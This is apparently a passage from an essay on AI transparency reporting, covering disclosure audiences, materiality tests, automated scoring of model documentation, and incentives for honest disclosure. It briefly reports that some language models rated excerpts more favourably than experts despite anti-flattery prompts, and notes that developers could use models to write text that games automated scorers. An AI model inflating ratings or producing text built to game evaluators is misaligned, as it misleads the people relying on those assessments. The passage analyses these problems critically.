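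An annex matches eight kinds of report to six audiences. It rates incident reports as a primary source for regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers, but of limited use to investors and civil society groups. Financial filings are a primary source for investors but of limited use to safety researchers. This suggests that a single form will struggle to serve everyone, since different audiences use different reports. But the ratings describe who reads these reports, not who would benefit from better ones, and they leave out ordinary chatbot users.

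The suggested questions vary in quality. "Who on the Board has responsibility for AI oversight?" calls for a name. Another question is whether the board has the necessary competence, and a company seems unlikely to answer no. The draft also encourages companies to combine numbers with explanations, which would help readers interpret an incident count.

Its central test lets the company decide what is material, which is a weakness. Companies could therefore leave nearly all the incidents Chincholikar and Chawla looked for out of their investor filings, perhaps lawfully. The test works better if the questioners decide which decisions the answers should support. Allison-Hope and Wallace, who both have professional ties to Partnership on AI, add that companies should report on a regular schedule and use the same methods and categories each year.

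### Letting AI models do the scoring

More detailed answers take longer to score, but AI models can help. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, built a system that scored the public documentation of 50 AI models for less than $3 in total. For each topic, the system searches the web, then three language models independently label the information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority label is used. Tests of safety and of critical risks, such as help with weapons, make up 45% of the total score.

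The biggest gap was in tests for deceptive behaviour, where the models lost 148 of a possible 200 points, compared with 124 for hallucinations and 116 for child safety. Consistent headings would make this information easier to find. In a sample that included 100 model cards, Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names, and information about usage appeared under 97 of them. They recommend that developers also publish their documentation in a standard format that software can read.

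I would not rely on the scores yet. The text describes 23 subsections, but the table of weights lists 36. Mamirov and colleagues don't explain what happens when the three language models choose three different labels, and they report no comparison with human scorers. They put xAI at about 80%, while it scored 14 out of 100 on the Transparency Index the same year. The two projects use different questions, and the Index puts much more emphasis on how a company built its model, but a person should have checked a gap that large.

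Two other studies did make that comparison. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), language models rated how well 120 excerpts about AI systems complied with the EU's AI Act. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median rating on all but seven excerpts. Some other models gave higher ratings than the experts did, even though the researchers had written the prompts to discourage flattery.

Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, had five models compare government and international policy documents on 15 topics and rate their similarity from 0 to 5. Three researchers also rated two of the pairs of documents, and the models' ratings differed from theirs by one to two points on average. One point is the difference between "largely aligned" and "partial overlap". The results also varied considerably between models. The researchers worked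 from summaries the models had written, so the comparison could not show what the models had overlooked.

Newer models could do the first round of scoring while people check a random sample, but even a model that reads documents better can't tell from them whether a drill took place. Developers can also use the same models to write text that scores as "detailed".

### Harder questions or more answers

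Demanding questions may discourage developers from responding. Half as many companies wrote reports for the Transparency Index in 2025 as in 2024, after the Index made several indicators stricter. The companies that declined gave other reasons, but a team that is "too busy" to answer 100 questions might have answered ten.

Suppose 20 developers would answer yes to a vague question and only eight to a narrow one. With the illustrative likelihood ratios used earlier, a reader who starts out 50% confident that a developer follows the practice would end at 61% for each of the 20, or at 90% for each of the eight. A hospital choosing a supplier is better off with the eight more informative answers. An official who wants to know how common the practice is across the industry has a harder choice, because the eight developers are probably better than average and the 20 vague answers are weak evidence.

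Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that without some protection from liability, developers may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks. That protection should cover prompt, honest reports of problems but not false ones, because protecting false reports would remove the incentive to answer truthfully.

Some regulators prefer to leave companies more discretion. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) quotes Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, as saying "we should resist the temptation to adopt prescriptive disclosure requirements". He thinks investors already learn how AI affects companies from disclosures made under existing rules. General rules adapt more easily to new technology, but they also give companies the discretion that led to so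 many optimistic filings.

Light voluntary forms have had some success. In the World Benchmarking Alliance's campaign, 52 of 76 companies responded in some way, and some acknowledged that the campaign had led them to publish information or to publish it sooner. According to IESE, a business school, one study found that companies reporting to CDP cut their emissions after they began to disclose, though the researchers concede that companies might do both to attract investors. Disclosure therefore may not have caused the cuts.

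Other climate research supports that caution. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) found little evidence of large or immediate emissions cuts after companies adopted long-term net zero commitments, though their estimates were consistent with gradual cuts. Some improvements in management had begun before the commitments. An AI developer that volunteers for a questionnaire may likewise have already been improving.

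A light form is still a sensible first step for a small company or a new subject, where the people asking don't yet know which details matter. The answers can show them which terms companies misunderstand and which records exist. Once they know that, they have little reason to keep asking a frontier developer whether it has a plan when they could ask for the date it last used one.
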